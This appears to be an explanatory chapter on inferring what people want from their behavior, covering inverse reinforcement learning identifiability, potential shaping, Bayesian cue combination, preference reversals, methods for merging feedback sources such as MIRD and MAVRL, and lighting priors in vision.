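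Suppose a card with reflectance 0.8 touches a card with reflectance 0.4, and in five pictures the luminance ratios across the border are 2, 2, 8, 2 and 2. In the third picture, the edge of a shadow fell along the border. Weiss's method takes the median, which is 2, the true ratio. The median could be wrong if a shadow's edge lay along the border in most of the pictures. The method recovers only ratios, so it still needs a rule for which gray is white.

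The matching assumption about people is that their wants stay fixed while their circumstances change. Its classic statement is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), which proposes that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person, and explain changes in behavior by changes in prices and incomes. Stigler and Becker objected that "tastes changed" can explain anything after the fact. For example, someone who listens to more and more classical music seems to be acquiring a taste for it. On Stigler and Becker's account, the listener wanted musical enjoyment all along, and practice has made each hour of listening yield more of it.

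### One town, one bus

Imagine a town with three places and a bus that runs from home to the café, from the café to the park, and from the park back home. At each step a person either stays put or takes the bus, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value. Here are two sets of wants the person might have:

| Place and action | Café fan | Bus fan |
|---|---|---|
| Home: stay | 0 | 0 |
| Home: take the bus | −1 | 26 |
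| Café: stay | 2 | −1 |
| Café: take the bus | −1 | −31 |
| Park: stay | 1 | 1 |
| Park: take the bus | −1 | −1 |

The café fan puts up with the bus to reach the café. The bus fan loves boarding at home, mildly dislikes the café, and stays there only because the bus out is so unpleasant. The two behave identically. Staying at the café forever is worth 20 to the café fan and −10 to the bus fan, so going there from home and staying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17 to the café fan and 26 − 0.9 × 10 = 17 to the bus fan.

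The bus fan's rewards come from the café fan's by *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each situation and changes the rewards to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s').$$

In the table, the potential Φ is −30 at the café and 0 elsewhere. This change adds 27 points when the person boards at home and subtracts 30 one step later. The two cancel, because 30 points one step later are worth 27 at boarding. Each extra step at the café subtracts 3 points and delays the 30-point subtraction by a step. The altered rewards for the commuter who stops at a bar were built the same way, with a potential of −1,000 at the bar.

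The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that, for a noisily rational person with a fixed discount factor and fixed dynamics (the rules for where each action leads), two reward functions produce the same choices if and only if they differ by potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) states the result in both economists' and computer scientists' terms, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves the version for IRL. The town has six rewards, but behavior there supplies only three independent probabilities, one for each place, and the three missing numbers are the three potentials.

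This ambiguity does no harm as long as the bus keeps its route. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that behavior determines how much better one plan is than another, even though it doesn't determine the rewards. For instance, every plan that starts from the café is worth exactly 30 points less to the bus fan than to the café fan, so both rank these plans the same way. An observer can even compare plans correctly in the original setting by using the logarithms of the choice probabilities as rewards, although this trivial solution failed when the commuter's bridge closed.

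### Turning the bus around

Now suppose roadworks reverse the route, so the bus runs from home to the park, then to the café, then back home. If we ignore noise, the café fan rides through the park to the café and stays there. The bus fan rides to the park and stays there, and would leave the café if they were in it. An observer can therefore tell the two apart after a week of the new route, even though years of the old route were not enough.

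Cao and colleagues worked out when a second environment is different enough. A change to the rewards escapes notice in both environments only if it is potential shaping in both, perhaps with different potentials:

$$\Phi_1(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi_1(s') = \Phi_2(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi_2(s').$$

When the person stays put, the equation reduces to 0.1Φ₁ = 0.1Φ₂, so the two potentials are equal everywhere. The bus from home leads to the café in one week and the park in the other, so the equation then requires the café and the park to have the same potential. Likewise, the bus from the café requires the park and home to have the same potential. All three places therefore have the same potential, and the rewards can differ only by a constant added to all of them, which affects no choice.

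A smaller change of route would have left some ambiguity. If only the bus from home changed, and it went to the park, the café and the park would still need equal potentials, but home could have a different one. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. The observer puts the equations into a matrix and checks that its rank, the number of independent equations, is 2*n* − 1, where *n* is the number of situations. In the town, the rank has to be 5. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments, and all of them passed.

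Different discount factors can take the place of different dynamics. Observing two people with the same wants but different amounts of patience would be enough to identify the rewards in the town, even on one bus route. This method works only if Stigler and Becker's stronger claim, that tastes are alike across people, is true.

Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the error in a new environment depends on how different the observed environments are. Suppose the bus takes the reversed route on only one trip in a hundred. The rank is still 5, but the potential at the café misstates the relative value of boarding at home by only 0.27 points, compared with 27 when the route is fully reversed, so the observer has to detect a difference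 a hundred times smaller.

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments an observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove that the rewards can't be identified if some feature of the situation, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends only on its own past. A person may love sunny days, but their choices can't show this because they don't affect the weather. An observer often doesn't need to identify the rewards to predict the best behavior in a new environment. In a simulated grid world with wind, watching four agents under four different wind patterns left the rewards unidentified but was enough to predict the best behavior under any other wind pattern.

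Watching a person in more situations may still leave ambiguity if rewards can depend on particular journeys. Reversing the route worked because the bus fan got the 26 points for boarding at home, wherever the bus went. If the points were only for riding from home to the café, they would disappear when the route changed. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that shaping of this kind leaves the best behavior unchanged under every possible dynamics, so no reversal would reveal it. The assumption that people's wants concern places and actions, rather than particular journeys between places, is another structural prior.

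Stronger structural priors can take the place of variety in the situations observed. Rolland and colleagues also simulated a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity drifts for reasons outside its control. Two environments gave a rank of 552, but fully identifying the reward required 799. When they assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the same two environments were enough to determine all three weights exactly.

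### Choosing which situations to watch

An observer who can choose the situations can learn faster than one who cannot. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer pick which of a fixed set of environments a simulated person acts in next. The observer first goes through the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then picks whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain and that matter for behavior in at least one of the environments.

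One experiment used 100 small mazes with three goals of unknown value. An observer that chose mazes from the start learned as much from 20 walks as an observer that took the mazes in turn did from 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave room to move, a noisily rational walker wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is worth more than another.

Choosing environments helps most when some are much more distinctive than others. Villin and colleagues tested this with ten such random environments, then tried the learned rewards in 1,000 new ones. The largest loss was 0.126 points for the observer that chose from the start, 0.196 for the one that took turns and 0.244 for one that watched a single environment. When all ten environments revealed the same things, choosing made no difference.

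Villin and colleagues also prove that the error within the set of environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In a new environment, there may be an additional error that only a better set of environments can reduce, because behavior there may depend on parts of the reward function that no environment in the current set reveals.

An appendix models people who don't fit the assumed model as acting exactly as noisy rationality predicts, but for rewards slightly different from their own. The learned rewards then serve the person about as well as their own behavior does, and more demonstrations can't remove the remaining error. If the model is wrong only about how carefully the person chooses, the bound on this error grows with the square of the mistake, so a 20% mistake allows four times as much error as a 10% one.

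This misspecification is mild, because the person must act on the *same* slightly wrong rewards in every environment. The smart pantry's owner doesn't meet that condition, since he or she seems to want opposite things in the shop and on the sofa.

### The planner and the map

Watching a person in many situations doesn't separate what they want from how they plan when the planner is unknown, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers every possible situation. In the town, both weeks also fit a person who has the café fan's rewards with every sign reversed and always plans the trips that work out worst by those reversed rewards. That person also rides to the café and stays, whichever way the bus runs.

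Seeing a person in varied situations can still help an observer who has narrowed the planners to a short list. When someone's preference for cake looks half as strong late at night, the observer could watch them choose between two films at that hour. If their preference between the films also looks half as strong as usual, tiredness explains both changes, just as a dimmer lamp explains why every patch in a room got darker. This inference assumes that tiredness affects all choices equally.

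The person's beliefs are also unknown. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who has much more information than most. The agent, an AI system, always chooses the option it expects to be best, and its expectations about the current setting are correct. The observer can see how well each outcome serves the agent's goal, and lacks only the agent's *world model*, its beliefs about what causes what.

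Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows how well each one works for its current patients, whose blood pressure also affects the disease. Its next patients will take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both match everything observed so far, but a different treatment is better for the new patients under each model. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the observer can conclude only that the AI expects the second treatment to do between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than the first.

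Watching the agent in settings where experimenters have fixed some of the relevant variables gives tighter limits. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, without learning how, the observer can't rule out either treatment from the agent's past behavior.

People can also be wrong about their surroundings, and then watching them in a second environment can mislead the observer. Suppose that for a few days the bus rider hasn't heard about the roadworks and keeps choosing with the same probabilities as before. An observer who assumes that the rider knows the new route has to explain why reversing the bus made no difference. In Cao and colleagues' equations, the only rewards that fit are the logarithms of the choice probabilities plus a constant. The second week was supposed to remove the ambiguity, but it would create a preference illusion, because the observer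 would conclude that the rider doesn't care where the bus goes and just likes boarding it at home.

### Do wants hold still?

The two weeks in the town provide a small check on the assumption of fixed wants, because they supply six independent probabilities and there are only five unknowns, not counting the constant. If the person's wants changed between the weeks, usually no single reward function will fit both. A failed check doesn't show which assumption was wrong, since a false belief or an unmodeled bias could also cause the failure.

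Psychologists have found such failures without any change of bus route. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, but the pattern still appeared in their experiments with real money.

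*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) argued from such results that people often don't have a preference until someone asks for it. They form one in response, and the way of asking affects the result. If so, the observer's problem is harder than working out the color of paint under an unknown light, because there may be no fixed preference to infer.

Consistent behavior doesn't rule this out. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), which also reported the social security number experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec played people an unpleasant noise, then asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. Both groups then named the lowest payment they would accept for listening to noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for more overall, but both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. An observer who varied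 only the length would find an orderly, apparently stable dislike of noise in either group, and wouldn't notice that an arbitrary question had set its level.

Defenders of stable preferences reply that a preference can stay the same while its expression varies, just as a surface's reflectance stays the same while its luminance varies. Some evidence about the bets supports them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, traced most reversals to people overpricing the riskier bet. Stating a price in dollars seems to draw attention to the size of the prize. An observer who knew about this distortion could correct for it, as the visual system corrects for the color of a lamp. But the observer would first need a normative assumption that the choice reflects the real preference and the price distorts it.

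The reply can also explain too much. Stigler and Becker keep the listener's tastes fixed by attributing the change to a hidden stock of musical experience, but if nobody measures that stock, it can account for any change. Likewise, a painter who may use any light can produce any series of pictures without changing the paint. The claim that tastes are fixed becomes testable when researchers measure the same people repeatedly and in different ways.

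*Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) measured risk-taking in 1,507 adults in 39 ways, including questionnaires, games played for money and reports of risky habits such as smoking. The questionnaires revealed a general tendency to take risks, which was highly stable in the 109 people who were retested six months later. That supports the idea of a lasting preference beneath variable behavior. However, what people said about themselves correlated only weakly with how they played the games, so an observer who saw only the games would have learned little about this tendency.

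## How should conflicting signs of a preference be combined?

An observer who has both the questionnaire answers and the game choices from the risk-taking study must decide how much to trust each and whether they reflect the same preference. Perception raises the same questions. Someone who looks at a cup while holding it gets one estimate of its width by sight and another by touch, and the two seldom match exactly. *Cue combination* means merging several uncertain signals about one hidden quantity into a single estimate.

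### Weighting cues by reliability

Suppose a hidden quantity *s* gives rise to two cues, *x₁* and *x₂*, each equal to *s* plus a random error. The errors are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve, and they average zero. They are also independent, so knowing one error doesn't help to predict the other. Their variances, or average squared sizes, are σ₁² and σ₂². The likelihood of both cues together is then the product of their separate likelihoods:

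$$p(x_1,x_2 \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\frac{(x_1-s)^2}{2\sigma_1^2}\Big)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{(x_2-s)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}\Big)$$

To find the *s* that makes this product largest, take the logarithm and set its slope to zero:

$$\frac{x_1-s}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{x_2-s}{\sigma_2^2}=0$$

Solving for *s* gives the best estimate, and the same algebra gives its variance:

$$\hat{s}=\frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2+x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}$$

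Each cue's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance. If one cue's typical error is twice the other's, its variance is four times as large and it gets a fifth of the weight. The combined estimate always has a lower variance than either cue alone. A Gaussian prior enters the formula as one more cue and pulls the estimate toward what the observer expected.

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people follow this rule. Four people judged the height of a virtual raised bar, about 55 mm tall, by sight, by touch or by both. They saw a three-dimensional image of the bar, made of dots, in a mirror, while two motorized devices pushed back against the thumb and index finger where the bar's edges would have been. This setup let Ernst and Banks make the seen height differ from the felt height by up to 6 mm, and make the image less reliable by scattering the dots in depth.

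They first measured each sense alone. By touch, people could reliably tell two bars apart when the heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, the figure was 4% with a clean image and 20% with the noisiest one. The rule predicts that sight should get about 82% of the weight with the clean image and 15% with the noisiest. The weights people used, and their precision when using both senses, were close to the predictions. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial and each bar lasted one second, so people must have adjusted the weights within that second. None of the participants noticed that the seen and felt heights sometimes differed.

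Later experiments have found many departures from the rule. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026) had people judge depth from two familiar visual cues, the object's size and the difference between the two eyes' images. On average, people were about as precise with both cues as the rule predicts, but 18 of 70 gained nothing from the second cue or did worse with it. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, people judged weight better by sight and touch together than by the better sense alone, though less well than they could have. In *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination*, Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2019) found a similar shortfall when people used sight and hearing to judge where events occurred and how fast they repeated.

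The rule is optimal only if the errors are Gaussian. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* shows that with other kinds of error, even someone who combines cues perfectly can fall short of the rule's prediction. Sensible average weights also don't prove that people merge cues, because someone who uses only one cue at a time can produce the same averages by picking the more reliable cue more often.

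In *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) repeated a well-known experiment on locating a sound and a flash, with 36 people instead of the original's six. They blurred the flash until each person located it about as badly as the sound, so people should have given the two roughly equal weight. Combining the two improved people's precision as predicted, but they gave sight too much weight, and the excess was statistically significant for 20 of the 36 people. They may have learned over a lifetime that eyes locate things better than ears do. Meijer and colleagues think it more likely that people weren't sure the sound and the flash came from the same place.

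### Do the cues have the same cause?

*Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* gives the example of a hunter looking for a bird in a tree, who sees a branch move and hears a chirp. If the bird moved the branch, both cues show where it is and combining them improves the hunter's aim, but if the wind did, the movement is irrelevant and combining it with the chirp makes the hunter's aim worse.

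Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built a model of an observer who takes this possibility into account. Before seeing or hearing anything, the observer gives a common cause (*C* = 1) some probability. Bayes' rule then updates it:

$$P(C=1 \mid x_1,x_2)=\frac{p(x_1,x_2\mid C=1)\,P(C=1)}{p(x_1,x_2\mid C=1)\,P(C=1)+p(x_1,x_2\mid C=2)\,P(C=2)}$$

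A common cause explains the flash and the sound well when these cues lie close together, but would require large, improbable errors when they lie far apart. The observer makes one estimate of the sound's location assuming a common cause and another assuming separate causes, then averages the two, weighting each by the probability of its assumption. The flash therefore has less effect on the sound's perceived location as the cues move apart.

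Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 people, who saw a flash and heard a burst of noise at the same moment and reported the position of each. The typical error was about 2° for sight and 9° for hearing. People heard fewer sounds at the flash than the weighting rule alone predicts. Given these errors, the rule would give sight 95% of the weight and place nearly every sound at the flash. A model that always merges the cues fit the answers much worse than one that never merges them. The causal model explained 97% of the variation in the answers, using four adjustable numbers for 250 data points. Its best fit gave a common cause a prior probability of only 0.28.

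The model also explains an odd finding from another experiment, in which people said on each trial whether the flash and the sound had one source or two. When they said two, they placed the sound farther from the flash than it was. Hearing is noisy, so a sound seems too near the flash on some trials and too far from it on others. People tend to say "one source" when the sound seems near, so the trials on which they say "two sources" are mostly those on which it seemed too far away. For the same reason, a researcher who studied only people whose statements clash with their choices would overestimate the clash.

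### A 2 from choices and a 7 from a survey

Choices, ratings, corrections and statements can all serve as cues to one reward function. Suppose the smart pantry tries to find out how much its owner values salad, on a scale from 0 to 10. The owner's choices suggest a value of 2, with variance 1. A survey suggests 7, with variance 4. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so

$$\hat{s}=0.8\times 2+0.2\times 7=3, \qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{1/1+1/4}=0.8.$$

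The variance would have been 0.8 even if both cues had been exactly 3, because its formula doesn't depend on the distance between them. But the distance matters. If both cues reflect the same value, their difference has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2. The actual difference of 5 is about 2.2 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one at least that large only about one time in forty.

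The causal model expresses this doubt as a probability. Suppose people's values for salad average 5 with a standard deviation of 3, and that a common cause and separate causes start out equally likely. The two readings are then about five times as probable under separate causes as under a common cause, so the probability of a common cause falls from 50% to 17%. If it had started at 90%, it would have fallen only to 64%. As with the flash and the sound, the answer depends heavily on a prior that the two readings can't supply.

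The choices and the survey may have separate causes. The choices may reflect what is quick to prepare, and the survey may reflect how the owner would like to eat or wants to appear. Finding two causes is enough for the hunter, who can then ignore the wind, but the pantry still has to order a particular amount of salad. The model doesn't determine which cause is the owner's preference, so the normative assumptions of Armstrong and Mindermann are needed again.

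### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Salad scores on a common scale are convenient, but most evidence about what people want comes in other forms, such as pushing a robot's arm aside or saying a few words to it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed treating all such behavior as a choice. The observer has to specify the set of options the person was choosing from, and a *grounding function* that translates each option into something the robot might do.

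| What the person does | Options the person had | What an option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes | the two routes | that route |
| Demonstrates a route | every possible route | that route |
| Pushes the robot's arm | every possible push | the planned route, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | switching it off, or doing nothing | stopping here, or finishing the planned route |
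| Says "stay off the rug" | everything the person might have said | any route that fits the words |

With *C* as the set of options and ψ as the grounding function, noisy rationality then gives a likelihood for any of these acts:

$$P(c \mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(b\,r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp\big(b\,r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug when its owner switches it off. Let *b* = 1, and let stopping be worth 0. If the owner minds about the rug, finishing the route is worth −2, and the formula gives an 88% chance of switching off. If the owner doesn't mind, finishing is worth 2, and the chance is 12%. Switching the robot off thus multiplies the odds that the owner minds by 7.4. If the owner also makes a remark that is three times as likely from a person who minds, the odds rise by a factor of 22 in total.

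One kind of evidence can also provide information that another lacks. When someone compares two routes that both end at the goal, their choice doesn't help the robot learn how much they value reaching it. A demonstration does, because the person could have gone somewhere else. But Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot never sees all the options the person had during a demonstration and may misjudge what they were, as with the diner who ate vegetables because everything else was closed.

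### Measuring how careful people are

In this formula, a higher *b* makes the observer rely more on that piece of evidence, as a higher inverse variance does for Gaussian cues. Researchers have often set *b* to the same constant, such as 1, for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue for measuring it separately for each kind, because steering a robot through a task can be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better.

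Their method resembles the first stage of the experiment with the bar. They give a person a known goal, ask for feedback that serves it, and find the *b* that makes this feedback most probable. In simulations, they used four known goals with five pieces of feedback for each, then tried to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces. The fitted *b* worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the default of 1 when the simulated person was very careless.

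Overestimating *b* does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person slips and picks an option that is 1 point worse than the alternative. The true reward function gives this choice a probability of 27% if *b* = 1 but 0.7% if *b* = 5, so at the higher value a single slip is strong evidence against the true reward function. If the person never slips, a low *b* leaves the observer less certain than necessary, but the true reward function is still among those that fit best. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

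The right *b* also affects whether a robot should ask for demonstrations or comparisons. Comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are careless, even if they are equally careless at both, but less informative when people are careful. A common method in robotics starts with demonstrations and refines the result with comparisons, regardless of the person.

In simulations and a study with people, fitting *b* helped even when the mistakes were systematic. The observer can use a fitted *b* to decide how much to discount a source, but not to correct for the direction of the source's errors. Calibration with an assigned goal may also miss the mistakes that matter most, since few people are tempted by Doritos while earning points for someone else's goal. Ghosal and colleagues mention that one could fit *b* while people pursue their own goals, but that would bring back the cake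 problem, in which choices determined only the product of *b* and value.

### When one of the models is wrong

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a woman who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A program that learns from language would infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from choices would infer with equal confidence that she prefers cake. At least one of the programs is using a wrong model. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may give in to cake against her better judgment.

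Multiplying the likelihoods gives a strange result here. Suppose there are three possibilities, equally likely at the start, with these invented likelihoods:

| What she wants | Likelihood of her words | Likelihood of her choices | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| Both equally | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

Each source makes "both equally" 45 times less likely than the answer it best supports. Yet rescaling the products to add up to one gives "both equally" a probability of 69%, and twice as much evidence of the same kind would raise it to 91%. The result would be a preference illusion that neither source supports. The merged salad score of 3 is a milder case, because it lies one standard deviation from the choices and two from the survey.

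Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the program to become less certain when its sources conflict. It can then do what is useful on either view, keep its options open and ask. Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design or MIRD, starts from the two conflicting reward functions and produces a whole distribution of them:

1. Draw a number *m* between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Simulate a batch of runs in which an agent pursues the first reward function in a share *m* of the runs and the second in the rest.
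3. Treat the whole batch as the work of one noisily rational person, and use IRL to find the reward function that best explains it.
4. Repeat with a new *m*.

Every reward function in the resulting distribution leads to behavior that is, on average, a mixture of the two original behaviors. So a noisily rational agent pursuing any of them satisfies the person's true preferences at least as well as one pursuing the worse of the two original reward functions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can offer a better guarantee. Where the two original reward functions lead to the same behavior, every reward function in the distribution does too. For example, if both lead the robot to use soap on the dishes, it doesn't need to ask whether to use soap.

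This caution can leave out some plausible preferences. Suppose an assistant can book a flight that costs $1 and takes 9 hours, or others at $2 and 5 hours, $6 and 2 hours, or $9 and 1 hour. The traveler has asked for the shortest flight but usually buys the cheapest. MIRD allows only mixtures of the $1 and $9 flights, but a traveler who values saving a dollar as much as saving an hour would want the $2 flight. A variant called MIRD-IF covers this traveler by also mixing the reward functions feature by feature, for instance taking the weight on money from one source and the weight on time from the other.

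A simulated kitchen illustrates a drawback of the extra breadth. The robot can turn flour into dough and then into cake or toast, or it can use the flour for pasta. One source strongly favors cake and the other strongly favors toast, while both mildly favor pasta. MIRD makes dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. MIRD-IF leaves the flour alone, because each source may be wrong about its favorite and the person may want pasta. Which robot is better depends on how likely both sources are to be wrong. The kitchen is a toy example, and MIRD would be slow in a realistic setting because every draw requires a full run of IRL.

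### Four kinds of feedback at once

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence on a larger scale. Its program learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops (moments when a supervisor halts the robot). Each kind of evidence has its own likelihood. For ratings, the program learns how good a run must be to earn each score. For stops, the chance of a halt rises with the value the robot has lost so far, and recent mistakes can count for more than old ones.

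In MAVRL, a neural network estimates the reward for each action in each situation, along with a variance. The network is trained to make all the feedback together as probable as possible, with penalties that keep the estimates near a simple prior and consistent with long-run values. Earlier methods that trained on several kinds of feedback often used weights picked by a programmer. MAVRL's weights come from the likelihoods, much as the weights on sight and touch come from their inverse variances.

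The table gives average scores for agents trained on the inferred rewards. A score of 0 matches random behavior, and 100 matches an agent trained on the true rewards. The first three tasks are small grid worlds.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
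| Trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

All four kinds of feedback together did best or nearly best on four of the six tasks. In Lunar Lander they did clearly worse than demonstrations alone, so adding true but less useful evidence can hurt in practice. The combination in the last column also had the advantage of more total feedback. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the three control tasks, but on the grids one informative kind often beat a mixture. Inferring a separate reward function from each kind and averaging them worked badly, scoring only 54.9 on the cliff task.

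Baur and colleagues also corrupted the feedback without accounting for it in the program. On the cliff task, the score with all four kinds of feedback stayed at 90 or above when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. It fell to 38 when the demonstrations were corrupted, about as low as when all four kinds were. The corruption made the demonstrations noisier than the program assumed. This amounts to overestimating *b*, the error that Ghosal and colleagues warn about, and it can give one source enough weight to override the rest.

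All of this feedback was simulated from a single true reward function, and MAVRL assumes that one exists. It multiplies likelihoods, as in the cake and toast example, without testing whether a rating and a demonstration have the same cause.

### When agreement misleads

Körding and colleagues reasonably assume that errors in sight and hearing are independent. That assumption is much less reasonable for two surveys of the same person, who may want to look healthy in both.

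Suppose each survey has an error variance of 4, and half of it comes from a bias that all the surveys share. If the errors were independent, averaging *n* surveys would give a variance of 4/*n*. The true figure is

$$2+\frac{2}{n},$$

because averaging reduces only the part that differs between surveys. With 100 surveys, an observer who assumes independence expects a typical error of 0.2 points. The real typical error is 1.4.

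Checking whether the cues agree won't reveal a shared bias, because the bias makes them agree more. The difference between two independent surveys would have a variance of 8, but here the variance is only 4. An observer who uses the causal model will see close agreement, conclude that the surveys have a common cause, and merge them. They do have a common cause, but it is partly the wish to look healthy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in MIRD, which follows its two sources wherever they agree, even on something the person doesn't want.

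Adding a less precise cue can therefore help more than adding another of the same kind, if its errors have different causes. In this example, a second survey lowers the variance from 4 to 3. A record of what the person orders when nobody is looking might have a variance of 8, twice that of a survey. If its errors are independent of the survey's, adding it to the first survey instead lowers the variance to 2.7.

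## Where do good priors come from?

The salad estimate relied on invented priors about how much people value salad and how often a survey and a choice share a cause. A real pantry would need a source for such priors. Murray wrote MIR's seven assumptions into the model himself, but human vision must get its assumptions another way. Vision scientists have measured one of these assumptions in individual people and changed it by training.

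### Light from above

A disk that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, but it looks like a dent when turned upside down. Either image could show either shape, because a bump lit from above reflects the same light to the eye as a dent lit from below. People see the first disk as a bump because they expect light to come from above.

Stone, Kerrigan and Porrill (2009), in *Where is the light?*, worked out how to measure this expectation for each observer. Each shaded disk fits exactly two scenes, a bump lit from direction θ and a dent lit from the opposite direction. The two likelihoods are equal, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds:

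$$\frac{P(\text{bump}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{dent}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{p(\text{bump})\,p(\theta)}{p(\text{dent})\,p(\theta+180^\circ)}$$

Here *p*(θ) is the probability the observer gives to light from direction θ. Eight people each judged disks shaded in 36 directions, over 1,152 trials with no feedback. All eight expected light from above and between 7° and 34° to the left. They had almost no general preference for bumps or dents.

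Each answer compares a direction only with its opposite, so many distributions fit the answers. Stone and colleagues therefore favored smooth distributions, which means they needed a prior of their own to estimate other people's priors.

They also had to assume how noisy the judgments were. Suppose someone sees a certain disk as a bump 84% of the time. At the noise level that Stone and colleagues assumed, this person treats light from above as 1.9 times as likely as light from below. With twice as much noise, the figure would be 3.7. The answers show which direction the person favors, but even with more trials they can't show how strongly, just as more choices of cake couldn't separate carefulness from liking.

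### One prior or several?

The favored direction varies with experience. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* (Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa, 2021) describes a study in which readers of Hebrew, which runs from right to left, had either no leftward bias or a much weaker one than readers of English.

Kobayashi and colleagues asked whether a person uses the same prior to judge shape and lightness. In the shape task, people said whether the middle of a shaded honeycomb bulged outward or inward. In the lightness task, they saw two identical gray panels, one rotated by 180°, and said which looked darker. The panel that seems to face the light tends to look darker, because a surface in stronger light must be a darker gray to reflect the same amount of light to the eye. The table shows the average assumed light direction for 20 people in each city.

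| | Judging shape | Judging lightness |
|---|---|---|
| Osaka | 22° left of overhead | 1° left |
| Milan | 15° left of overhead | 1° right |

In both cities, people with a strong leftward bias in one task did not reliably have one in the other. The correlation in Osaka was 0.05, but with only 20 people, the true correlation could be from about −0.4 to 0.5. The difference between the average directions is therefore stronger evidence for separate priors.

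An earlier study by Wendy Adams (2007) found positive correlations between shape, visual search and reflectance tasks. In her reflectance task, participants judged whether differences between the faces of an object came from light or pigment, rather than which surface looked darker. The number of lighting priors a person has may therefore depend on how finely researchers divide the tasks.

### Correcting sight by touch

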